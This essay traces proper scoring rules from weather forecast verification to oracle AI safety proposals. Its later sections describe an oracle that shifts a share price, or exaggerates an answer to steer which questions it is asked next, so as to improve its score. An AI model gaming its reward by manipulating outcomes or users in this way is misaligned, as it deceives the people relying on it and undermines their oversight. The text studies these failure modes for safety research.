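# How forecast-verification scoring rules entered oracle AI safety proposals

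## Scoring rules, oracle AI and the question that links them

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the formula calculates a score from that probability and whether it rained. Meteorologists call this kind of grading "forecast verification", and one of them, Glenn Brier, published the best-known rule in a 1950 paper. During the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the theory of scoring rules also found applications in economics and psychology and became a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

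Under some of the scoring rules used to rank forecasters, a forecaster who wants the best possible score should report what she believes. In the 2010s, AI safety researchers borrowed these rules for oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A rule that makes honesty the best policy for a weather forecaster might do the same for a machine that knows far more than the people consulting it.

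Weather is an easy case to start with, though, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains and has little bearing on how hard the next day's forecast will be. An oracle's answers might well change both the events it forecasts and the questions it is asked next.

### Why the obvious payment fails

Suppose a farmer pays a forecaster one cent for each percentage point of probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she forecasts a 70% chance of rain and it rains, she earns 70 cents. If it stays dry, she earns 30 cents, because her forecast implied a 30% chance of a dry day. The scheme looks fair, since more confidence in the right outcome earns more money.

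Suppose she believes that rain has a 70% chance. An honest report earns her 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents on average. A report of 100% earns a dollar when it rains and nothing otherwise, which averages 70 cents. Each point she adds to her report gains a cent with probability 0.7 and loses a cent with probability 0.3, so she should report 100%. The farmer then hears "100%" whether the forecaster is nearly sure of rain or thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

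Cosma Shalizi's teaching notes, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), include the same result as an exercise, using a penalty instead of a payment. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. The same problem arises when a forecast spreads probability over a continuous range, as for temperature. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a payment equal to the probability density at the observed value, "despite its intuitive appeal", leads forecasters to overstate the probability of the values they already think most likely. Meteorologists call this hedging, a term that covers any report that departs from the forecaster's belief in order to improve her expected score, including a report bolder than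 the belief.

### The Brier score for a belief of 0.7

Brier's rule squares the distance. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so it works as a penalty, and lower is better. A forecaster who reports 0.7 pays 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. With a belief of 0.7 she expects to pay

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

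If she exaggerates to 0.9, she pays only 0.01 when it rains but 0.81 when it stays dry:

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The exaggeration costs her 0.04 on average, which is the square of the 0.2 by which she misreported. This is no accident of the numbers. Write $p$ for her belief and $r$ for her report. Her expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $(r-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, which she can reduce to zero by reporting $r = p$. The other term, $p(1-p)$, measures how uncertain the event is. It equals 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.21 at a belief of 0.7, 0.09 at 0.9 and zero at certainty. A weather forecaster cannot change this term, but an oracle whose answers affect events may be able to, and much of the later trouble with oracles comes from this.

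(Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared differences over every possible outcome, rain and dry alike. That doubles all the figures here and leaves the best report where it was.)

The table compares four reports by a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7. The last column gives the logarithmic score, another widely used rule, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better.

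| Report | Farmer's payment, expected (cents) | Brier score, expected | Extra Brier cost of misreporting | Logarithmic score, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.09 | minus infinity |

Honest reporting gives a forecaster the best expected result under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but not under the farmer's payment. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty more heavily because it has no lower limit, while the Brier penalty for a report of 1.0 is modest.

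Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, whatever that belief is. A rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well. A rule can be proper and still useless for eliciting a probability. Gneiting and Raftery's example is a rule that gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 if it does not. Our forecaster expects a score of 0.7 whether she honestly reports 0.7 or instead reports 0.6 or 0.99, since all three reports name rain as the likelier outcome. She therefore has no incentive to report her exact probability. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, which are strictly proper, only a report of 0.7 gives her the best expected score.

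Honest reporting gives a better score only on average. On any single rainy day the forecaster who said 0.9 outscores the one who said 0.7, and most days here are rainy. The honest forecaster has a better expected score according to her own belief, and if that belief matches the long-run frequency, she also ends up with the better record. Shalizi's notes illustrate this with two forecasters, Alice and Babur, who face the same long run of events. Alice has the right probability and Babur a wrong one, so Alice scores better over the long run under any strictly proper rule. Such a rule therefore rewards accurate beliefs as well as honest reporting of them.

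### Oracle AI and the appeal of a reward for accuracy

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), define an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were concerned about a superintelligent system with flawed goals, which would have great power to direct the future, and confining it to answers looked like a way to limit that power. They judged that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but was still potentially dangerous. People act on answers, so an oracle with goals of its own could choose its words to steer them, perhaps into giving it more freedom.

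So the designer has to decide what to reward the oracle for. Rewarding answers that users like would encourage flattery. Rewarding good consequences would require the designer to write down which consequences are good, which is the problem an oracle was supposed to avoid. Rewarding accuracy requires much less, because a forecast can be scored with just the question, the answer and a record of what happened.

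With a strictly proper scoring rule, the client can reward honest forecasts without knowing the right probability, which matters a great deal when the forecaster is cleverer than the client. The farmer cannot tell whether 0.7 was a reasonable forecast, but he can still calculate its Brier score once he knows the outcome. A forecaster who wants a good score expects to do best by reporting the probability he believes. If the argument carries over to AI, people could get honest probabilities from a system whose reasoning they cannot check.

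Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues explain in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that proper scoring rules have drawn honest reports from human experts, so they could serve as the objective for oracle AIs. Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke had already used this reasoning in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which proposed a "counterfactual oracle" rewarded by a proper scoring rule only when nobody reads its answer.

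For a person, honesty means saying what one believes. To call an AI model's reports honest, Oesterheld and colleagues have to assume that the model has beliefs definite enough for its reports to match or fail to match. They also assume that the expert, human or machine, picks its report to maximise its expected score. A scoring rule determines which report scores best, but whether a trained system seeks that report depends on how its developers trained it.

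Machine learning already used scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the loss developers use to train large language models to predict text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. A model predicting text in an existing training set is in the same position as a weather forecaster, because its predictions don't change the outcome, whereas an oracle's answers to live questions about the future can.

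### An answer can change its own outcome

A performative prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its other everyday examples include traffic and stock-price forecasts.

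A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home, which makes the race closer.

Suppose an oracle scored with the Brier score must give the probability that a share price will rise this week. If it answers 0.7, the chance of a rise stays at 0.7, but if it answers 0.9, enough people buy the share to lift the chance to 0.9. Both answers are honest in one sense, because each matches the probability the oracle assigns once it has answered. But the expected penalty is 0.21 for answering 0.7 and only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 for answering 0.9. An oracle that minimizes its expected penalty will therefore answer 0.9 and move the market.

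In the formula above, the misreporting term is zero for both answers. The whole gain comes from $p(1-p)$, the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster could not change when the event was rain. The theory of proper scoring holds $p$ fixed while $r$ varies, so it assumes that the report does not change the outcome it is scored against. We can call this assumption the independence condition. Without it, a strictly proper rule still penalises a mismatch between report and belief, but it also rewards making the world easier to predict. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that such an incentive could have bad effects in areas such as inflation, crime and healthcare, where the most predictable outcome may not be one that anybody wants.

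### An answer can change later questions and scores

An oracle can gain from a misleading answer even when it cannot influence the event it is forecasting. In the rain example, where the oracle believes the probability of rain is 0.7, suppose its users choose tomorrow's question based on today's answer. If it answers 0.7, they will ask about something close to a coin toss, for which even an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.25. If it answers 0.9, they will ask about something with a probability of 0.99, for which the expected penalty is about 0.01.

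The oracle's total penalty over the two days is then 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46 if it answers honestly today, and 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26 if it exaggerates today and answers honestly tomorrow. The oracle does better by misreporting if it counts tomorrow's score as well as today's, even though the rain was independent of the forecast and the scoring rule was strictly proper on both days.

A myopic oracle has no such motive, because it optimizes only its score on the current question and ignores effects on later questions or scores. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, 2023) describes a myopic oracle as one that considers each prediction in isolation, while a non-myopic oracle also weighs a prediction's effects on the other predictions it will make. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, 2021) warns that myopic training is not sufficient for myopic cognition,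 since an AI trained on rewards that cover one question at a time may still plan across questions.

Myopia does not restore the independence condition. Even a perfectly myopic oracle will answer 0.9 about the share price, because that answer improves its score on that question. Independence does not make an oracle myopic either, as the rain example shows. Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses its prediction without regard to any effect of making it, whether on the event in question or on anything later. This property is stronger than myopia, and they wrote that they did not know how to train for it.

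A human weather forecaster could do little to exploit the share-price trick or the choice of tomorrow's question, so the scoring rules worked for her without anyone having to guarantee either condition by design. Which conditions of the original theory did the oracle designs meet, which did they state as assumptions, and which did they leave unaddressed? When did researchers see that an oracle's honesty also depended on its caring only about the current question?

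## From weather verification to a theory of honest reporting, 1884 to 2007

Meteorologists ran into trouble with scoring well before they forecast in probabilities. In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes. Twice a day from March to May he had labelled each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States "favorable" or "unfavorable" to tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table:

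| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times (98.2%) without "any study of the meteorological record".

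Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true. If he had forecast no tornado each time, he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72, so he scored a lower percentage correct than someone who knew nothing and never forecast a tornado. Anyone graded on the percentage correct should forecast a tornado only when its chance is above one half, which was rare in Finley's districts. But a town would surely want to know that its chance of a tornado was 28% when the chance elsewhere was under 1%.

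Gilbert blamed the assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting none are equally difficult. He proposed a measure that leaves out the correct "no tornado" forecasts and subtracts the hits Finley could have expected by luck (about 1.8 for 100 tornado forecasts made at random). Finley scored 0.216 out of 1. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 28 out of 51, and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which he raised a false alarm, 72 out of 2,752, which gave 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle devised a third measure, which gave 0.142, though a forecaster who was wrong every time would also score a perfect 1 on it.

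These measures give no credit for forecasting "no tornado" every day, but forecasters can still tailor their forecasts to raise their expected scores. Under Peirce's measure, for example, each tornado forecast adds 1/51 to the score if it is right and subtracts 1/2,752 if it is wrong, so forecasting a tornado raises the expected score whenever the chance of one is above about 1.8%. Under percentage correct, the threshold is 50%. When forecasters must answer yes or no, how likely a tornado has to be before they have reason to forecast it therefore depends on the measure.

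Forecasters can avoid the threshold by stating the probability itself. According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, W. E. Cooke started giving rough probabilities in Western Australia in 1905. In the United States, E. B. Garriott objected that this practice "would confuse even the patient interpolator".

### Brier's score at the Weather Bureau

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau described forecasters who either ignored the verification system or let it determine their forecasts, by "hedging" or "playing the system". He thought they were tempted to hedge because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a verification scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible in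 general, but that it could be done when forecasters stated probabilities.

Suppose there are $n$ occasions, and on each of them the weather falls into one of $r$ classes, such as rain and no rain. Let $f_{ij}$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to class $j$ on occasion $i$, and let $E_{ij}$ be 1 if that class occurs and 0 if it does not. Brier's score is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2 .$$

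Brier's original score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that always give the wrong class a probability of 1. With two classes, it is twice the single squared difference from the earlier rain example.

Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who said 20% every time, based on climate records, would have scored 0.44. So a forecaster gets a little credit for noticing that the whole period is wetter than usual, and much more for telling the wet days from the dry ones.

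Finley does better under this score too. Suppose he had said 28% for each district he labelled favourable and 0.85% for each of the others, which are the frequencies in the table. His average squared error, counting the tornado class only, would have been 0.0153. This somewhat overstates his skill, since he could not have known those frequencies in advance. A constant forecast of 1.8%, the overall frequency, would have scored 0.0179, and a constant forecast of zero would have scored 0.0182. The improvement from 0.0179 to 0.0153 is 14.2%, the same figure as Doolittle's measure, and the two always agree when the probabilities come from the table in this way.

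Brier wrote that his score encourages "unbiased estimates of the probability of each event", and that a forecaster who tries to beat it by putting down only zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". He proved only that a forecaster who has to give the same forecast on every occasion scores best by giving the actual frequencies. Border writes that people generally credit Brier with showing that strictly proper rules exist, but he finds Brier's argument hard to follow. Only a small step is missing, because the same calculation, with the forecaster's beliefs in place of the frequencies, shows that she expects to score best by reporting what she believes.

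The Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section had already tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. Brier attributed most of the early criticism to misunderstanding, or to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with confidence. *A new measure of forecast skill using the Brier score* (1988) describes the score as one of the most widely used for rain probabilities. By then, the National Weather Service was using a slightly modified version from 1963.

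### Good's fee for an adviser

The British statistician I. J. Good treated the problem as one of payment. In section 8 of "Rational Decisions" (1952), he asked what fee a firm should pay an adviser who supplies it with probabilities. In an index to his collected work, Good (2002) cross-references "Accuracy incentives for probability estimators" to "Fees, fair".

Good proposed paying the adviser his logarithmic score. The firm can add a constant so that a forecast of 50% earns nothing. With logarithms to base 2, an adviser who says 70% then receives 0.49 units if the event occurs and owes the firm 0.74 if it does not. If he believes the probability is 70%, he expects to earn about 0.12 units. Border credits Good with proving that this rule is strictly proper.

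The logarithmic penalty is the number of bits of information a forecaster gains from seeing the outcome. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* describes a guessing game in which someone tries to identify a number between 1 and 1,024. Each answer that halves the remaining possibilities doubles the probability of the right number and supplies one bit. A weather forecaster who gave rain a 50% chance also gains one bit when she sees whether it rained. If she gave rain a 25% chance and it rains, she gains two.

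It is also the only proper rule of a certain simple kind. Suppose there are three or more possible outcomes, and the payment depends only on the probability $q$ that the adviser gave to the one that occurred, through some smooth function $f(q)$. Let his beliefs be $p_1, p_2, p_3$. If he moves a sliver of reported probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, his expected payment changes in proportion to

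$$p_1 f'(q_1) - p_2 f'(q_2).$$

For honest reporting to maximize his expected score, this must be zero when his reports equal his beliefs, so $p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2)$ for every possible pair of beliefs. Then $x f'(x)$ is the same for all $x$, and $f$ must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966. The argument fails with only two outcomes, because the second probability is always one minus the first. In that case, the Brier score also rewards honest reporting.

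The same three authors complained that the rule was impossible to use in practice because nobody can give a student a score of minus infinity. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to assign zero probability to something that then happens. McCutcheon answers that a forecaster who gave a one-in-a-trillion chance to what happened loses only about 40 bits, so anyone who avoids an outright zero is safe. That seems right for careful forecasters, but it doesn't help one who rounds small probabilities down to zero. The dispute is about how harshly to punish errors, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly either way.

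### Grading forecasts and paying for honesty

Grading forecasts, as Brier did, has different requirements from buying them, as Good did. The psychologist J. Frank Yates points out that a rule need not be proper to measure how well a collection of forecasts matched events. If the forecasts have already been made, the formula can't change them. But forecasters who know the formula in advance and care about the result may not report what they believe. In a set of slides, Gneiting tells an imaginary client that G is his best assessment and that the client expects him to quote G, then asks, "however, will I do so?"

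During the 1960s, researchers in several fields began to treat grading and payment as one problem. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so he needed a way to measure beliefs. One way is to use a penalty that is smallest when people state their real degree of belief. In 1965 he applied this idea to examinations in which students spread probability over the possible answers instead of ticking one. Shuford and his colleagues were also writing about students and test items around the same time.

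In 1967 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein turned Brier's informal complaint about hedging into a formal definition. It let people check mathematically whether a verification score would ever give a forecaster who wanted a good result a reason to hedge. Winkler and Murphy (1968) presented several scoring rules as measures of an assessor's "goodness". Gneiting and Raftery traced the word "proper", in the sense of giving no reason to hedge, to that paper.

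Leonard Savage, an American statistician, gave the subject its standard treatment in "Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations" (1971). He died that November, a month before the paper appeared. The paper grew out of at least ten years of discussions with de Finetti, as Sono recounts in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006). Nine of the ten sections in Savage's paper are mathematical, and the last is called "Practical sidelights".

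Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three things people mean by a good forecast: consistency (it matches the forecaster's judgment), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody make a decision). A verifier can observe quality but cannot directly observe consistency. A strictly proper scoring rule still encourages consistency, because a forecaster can maximize her expected quality score only by reporting her actual judgment. Someone outside meteorology had already linked honesty to value.

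### McCarthy's weatherman

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published a short paper in 1956 called "Measures of the value of information". In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem it addressed. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he announces and the weather that follows, and the payment should get him to reveal his actual probabilities. The weatherman can also carry out experiments at his own expense, and the client wants him to choose the ones that the client would choose if facing the same costs. McCarthy's solution was to sell the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

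Suppose a farmer can cut his hay today or wait. If he cuts, he earns 100 if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. If he waits, he earns 40 either way. With a probability $p$ of rain, cutting earns $100(1-p)$ on average, so he should cut when $p$ is below 0.6. Now suppose the farmer acts on a weatherman's report and pays the weatherman whatever the field earns. A weatherman who believes rain has a 70% chance expects 30 if the farmer cuts and 40 if he waits, so he wants the farmer to wait, and an honest report achieves that. In general, the weatherman can never expect to gain by lying, because an honest report leads the farmer to do what the weatherman would have done with the field himself.

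The arrangement also gives the weatherman the right incentive to run experiments. Suppose an experiment would shift his belief from 0.7 to either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal chances. At 0.5 the farmer should cut and expect 50, and at 0.9 he should wait and get 40, for an average of 45. Without the experiment he gets 40, so the information is worth 5. Since the weatherman now collects the proceeds, he will run the experiment if it costs him less than 5.

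The best expected earnings, plotted against the probability of rain, form a line that slopes down from 100 to 40 and then runs flat. This graph is convex, which means that it never rises above a straight line drawn between any two of its points. Convexity is why information never has negative value here. For example, the average of the values at 0.5 and 0.9 can't be lower than the value at 0.7.

But the payment in the hay field example is only proper, since a report of 0.95 leads to the same decision as a report of 0.7. To make honesty strictly best, the graph must curve everywhere. McCarthy stated the general theorem in 1956 but, as Border notes, left out the proof. Hendrickson and Buehler gave one in 1971. McCarthy told Shubik that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error affecting the case with only two kinds of weather. By then, McCarthy said, he had lost interest, and he never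 understood exactly what was wrong.

### The convex function behind every proper rule

The theorem states that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, and every convex function gives a proper scoring rule. The case of a single event is enough to see why. Let $x$ be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, let $r$ be the reported probability and $p$ the forecaster's belief, and count scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Choose a convex function $G$ on the probabilities from 0 to 1, with slope $G'$. (If $G$ has a corner, use the slope of any line that touches the graph there without going above it.) Then define the score as

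$$S(r,x) = G(r) + G'(r)(x-r).$$

The forecaster's report determines a point on the curve, and the scorer draws the tangent there. The forecaster's score is the height of the tangent at $x=1$ if the event occurs, and at $x=0$ if it does not.

To prove that this rule is proper, take the expected score. The score is a straight-line function of $x$, and the forecaster's expectation of $x$ is $p$, so she expects

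$$G(r) + G'(r)(p-r) \le G(p).$$

The left side is the height at $p$ of the tangent drawn at $r$, and a convex curve never falls below its tangents. If she reports $r=p$, the left side equals $G(p)$, its maximum. If $G$ is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, each tangent touches the curve at only one point, so every other report gives a lower value.

Gneiting and Raftery also give a short argument in the other direction. Start from any proper rule and fix a report. The expected score for that report, plotted against the forecaster's belief, is a straight line. There is one such line for each possible report, and properness means that the honest report's line is the highest at the forecaster's actual belief. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. Call that edge $G$. The honest line touches it at $p$ and stays on or below it elsewhere, so the rule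 has the form given above. (They need a mild technical condition, which allows a score of minus infinity only for a forecast that turns out to have been wrong in the way that the logarithmic score punishes.)

To recover the Brier score, take $G(p) = -p(1-p) = p^2 - p$, whose slope is $2p-1$. If the event occurs, the score is

$$r^2 - r + (2r-1)(1-r) = -(1-r)^2,$$

and if it does not, the score is $r^2 - r - r(2r-1) = -r^2$. For the logarithmic score, take $G(p) = p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, whose slope is $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$. If the event occurs, the score is

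$$r\ln r + (1-r)\ln(1-r) + (1-r)\left[\ln r - \ln(1-r)\right] = \ln r,$$

and the same steps give $\ln(1-r)$ if it does not.

| | Brier score as a reward | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Convex function $G(p)$ | $-p(1-p)$ | $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ |
| Score if the event occurs | $-(1-r)^2$ | $\ln r$ |
| Score if it does not | $-r^2$ | $\ln(1-r)$ |
| Expected loss from misreporting | $(p-r)^2$ | $p\ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$ |

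The last row is the gap between the curve and the tangent. For the forecaster who believed 0.7 and said 0.9, the tangent to the Brier curve at 0.9 has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so at 0.7 its height is −0.09 − 0.16 = −0.25. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21, so the gap is 0.04, which matches the loss from exaggerating calculated earlier. For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard information-theory measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

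The construction is the same for more than two outcomes, except that the tangent line becomes a tangent plane. Brier's original score, which sums over all the classes, comes from $G(p) = \sum_j p_j^2 - 1$.

The height of the curve is the score that an honest forecaster expects. A strictly convex curve can't be level, so under every strictly proper rule she expects better scores on some events than on others. This is an inconvenience for weather services. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced the same situations, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast. The problem is more serious when a forecaster can affect which event she has to forecast.

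The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. Border states this assumption, and economists wrote much more about when it holds.

### Savage's rule for expectations and Schervish's decisions

Savage's paper covered expectations as well as probabilities. A client might want to know the average rainfall that the forecaster expects, without asking for a probability for every possible amount. Let $F$ be the quantity once it is known, let $o$ be the forecaster's answer and let $g$ be a convex function. The reward is

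$$g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o).$$

This is the tangent construction again, with $F$ in place of $x$. The forecaster's expected score is $g(o) + (E[F]-o)\,g'(o)$, which is never more than $g(E[F])$, so she does best by answering $o = E[F]$. If $F$ can only be 0 or 1, its expectation is a probability, and the rule becomes the one for single events.

With $g(o) = o^2$, the reward is $2oF - o^2$. Suppose the forecaster thinks 0 and 10 millimetres of rain are equally likely. She expects a reward of 25 for answering 5, but nothing for answering 0 or 10. Armstrong and O'Rorke later used Savage's form for their counterfactual oracle.

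The form leaves the client free to choose the convex function. Mark Schervish, an American statistician, showed in 1989 what that choice amounts to for yes-or-no events. Picture a person who can pay a cost $q$ to protect against a loss of 1. She should protect if the probability of the event is above $q$. If she goes unprotected and the event occurs, she loses $1-q$ more than she had to. If she protects and it does not occur, she has wasted $q$. Now imagine a crowd of such people with different values of $q$, who all act on the same forecast $r$. The forecaster's penalty is the total of their avoidable losses. When the event occurs, the people with $q$ above $r$ were left unprotected, so the penalty is

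$$\int_r^1 (1-q)\,w(q)\,dq,$$

where $w(q)$ describes how many people face each cost. When it does not occur, the people with $q$ below $r$ have wasted their money, and the penalty is

$$\int_0^r q\,w(q)\,dq.$$

Under some technical conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from a constant for each outcome. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of costs, however narrow, includes some people, because any misreport then misleads someone. The hay field involved a single decision with a threshold of 0.6, so beliefs of 0.7 and 0.95 led to the same choice.

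The weight $w$ is the second derivative of $G$, which measures how sharply the curve bends. For the Brier score it is 2 everywhere, so all decisions are weighted equally. For the logarithmic score it is $1/(q(1-q))$, which grows without limit near 0 and 1. A client deciding about rare disasters might therefore have reason to prefer the logarithmic score, while one with a broad mix of everyday decisions might prefer the Brier score.

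### The general theory and a contest in Southampton

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, McCarthy's characterization applied to a finite list of outcomes, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to probability densities on the real line. Gneiting and Raftery, whose report appeared as a journal article in 2007, extended it to general kinds of outcome with a simpler proof. They also gave a rigorous form of Savage's version, which he had called "figurative".

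The general theory was useful in practice because statisticians were still introducing scores that rewarded dishonesty. One criterion from the 1990s for choosing between statistical models favors forecasts that appear accurate and precise. It adds the squared error of a forecast's average to the forecast's spread, and a lower total is better. Gneiting and Raftery point out that a forecaster can reduce the total by reporting her average as a certainty, since that removes the spread and leaves the error unchanged. They recommend the continuous ranked probability score for forecasts of a number such as temperature. This score is calculated by taking the Brier score of the forecast that the number will fall at or below a given threshold, and adding up these Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

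Even a strictly proper rule can fail if the organisers apply it to the wrong kind of outcome. A forecasting contest at a machine-learning workshop in Southampton in April 2005 used the logarithmic score on probability densities. A density can be as tall as one likes over a sufficiently narrow range, because only the area under it has to equal one. That does no harm if the outcome can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, but some of the contest's quantities took only certain separate values, so the contest did not meet a condition for the score to be strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the score then encouraged entrants to put artificially tall spikes on those values. Limiting the forecasts to the values that can occur removes the problem.

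### Terms that depend only on the outcome

Different-looking rules can create identical incentives. Suppose a client multiplies a proper score by a positive constant $c$ and adds a payment $k(x)$ that depends on the outcome but not on the report:

$$S^*(r,x) = c\,S(r,x) + k(x).$$

The forecaster expects $c$ times her old expected score, plus the expected value of $k(x)$ under her belief $p$. The second part does not contain $r$, so her report doesn't affect it and her best report stays the same. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* calls two such rules "equivalent". McCarthy's side bet on the weather is a term of this kind. So is $F^2$ in Savage's rule with $g(o)=o^2$, since $2oF - o^2 = F^2 - (F-o)^2$. Apart from this term, Savage's rule is squared error.

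Multiplying by something that depends on the outcome is not safe. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which compares a forecaster's errors with those of a simple reference forecast, such as the usual frequency of rain for the season. One common version is

$$1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{reference's Brier score}}.$$

Suppose the usual frequency of rain is 30% and the forecaster, on a single day, believes the chance is 70%. The reference forecast scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so dividing by its score makes an error on a dry day count more than five times as heavily as the same error on a rainy day. If she honestly reports 70%, her expected skill is −0.76. If she reports 30%, it is zero, the highest she can get, so she does best by repeating the climate records even though the score is meant to measure what she adds to them.

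Gneiting and Raftery report that Murphy analysed this kind of hedging in 1973 and found that its benefit becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With many forecasts, the reference's average score is nearly constant, and dividing by a constant creates no incentive to hedge.

We can discard $k(x)$ only if the probability of the outcome is the same for every report, because otherwise the expected value of $k(x)$ would depend on the report. Oesterheld and colleagues note that earlier work, which they list from Brier through Good, McCarthy and Savage to Gneiting and Raftery, assumes this independence condition.

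Suppose the oracle that forecasts whether a share price will rise can affect that price. If it answers 0.7, the chance of a rise is 0.7, but if it answers 0.1, frightened investors sell and the chance falls to 0.1. Under the Brier score, written as a reward, it expects −0.21 for answering 0.7 and −0.09 for answering 0.1, so it answers 0.1 and the price probably falls. If the rule also adds one point whenever the price rises, the expected rewards become 0.49 and 0.01, and the oracle answers 0.7. The two rules are equivalent for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the weather, but a designer who chooses between them for simpler algebra also affects whether the share price is likely to rise.

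## Conditions that economists and statisticians attached to honest scoring, 1954 to 2014

McCarthy stated the independence condition explicitly in 1956. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, quotes his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". The principal is the client who pays for the forecast, so the condition excludes both a forecaster who sabotages the event and a client who changes it by acting on the forecast.

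Honest reporting under a strictly proper rule depends on this and several other conditions:

- The report does not change the outcome (the independence condition).
- The forecaster gains or loses nothing from the outcome except through the score (the no-stake condition).
- An extra point is worth the same to her however many points she already has. Economists call this linear utility, or risk neutrality.
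- Her report does not affect what she can earn from later reports, or she ignores the effect.
- The client records the outcome correctly.
- She does in fact try to maximize her expected score.

Economists and statisticians worked on these conditions separately over about sixty years, often by finding cases in which one of them failed.

### Public forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason was that an authoritative public forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Two papers from 1954 replied to this kind of pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Simon wrote that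 he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which may. They asked when a public prediction could change events and still come true.

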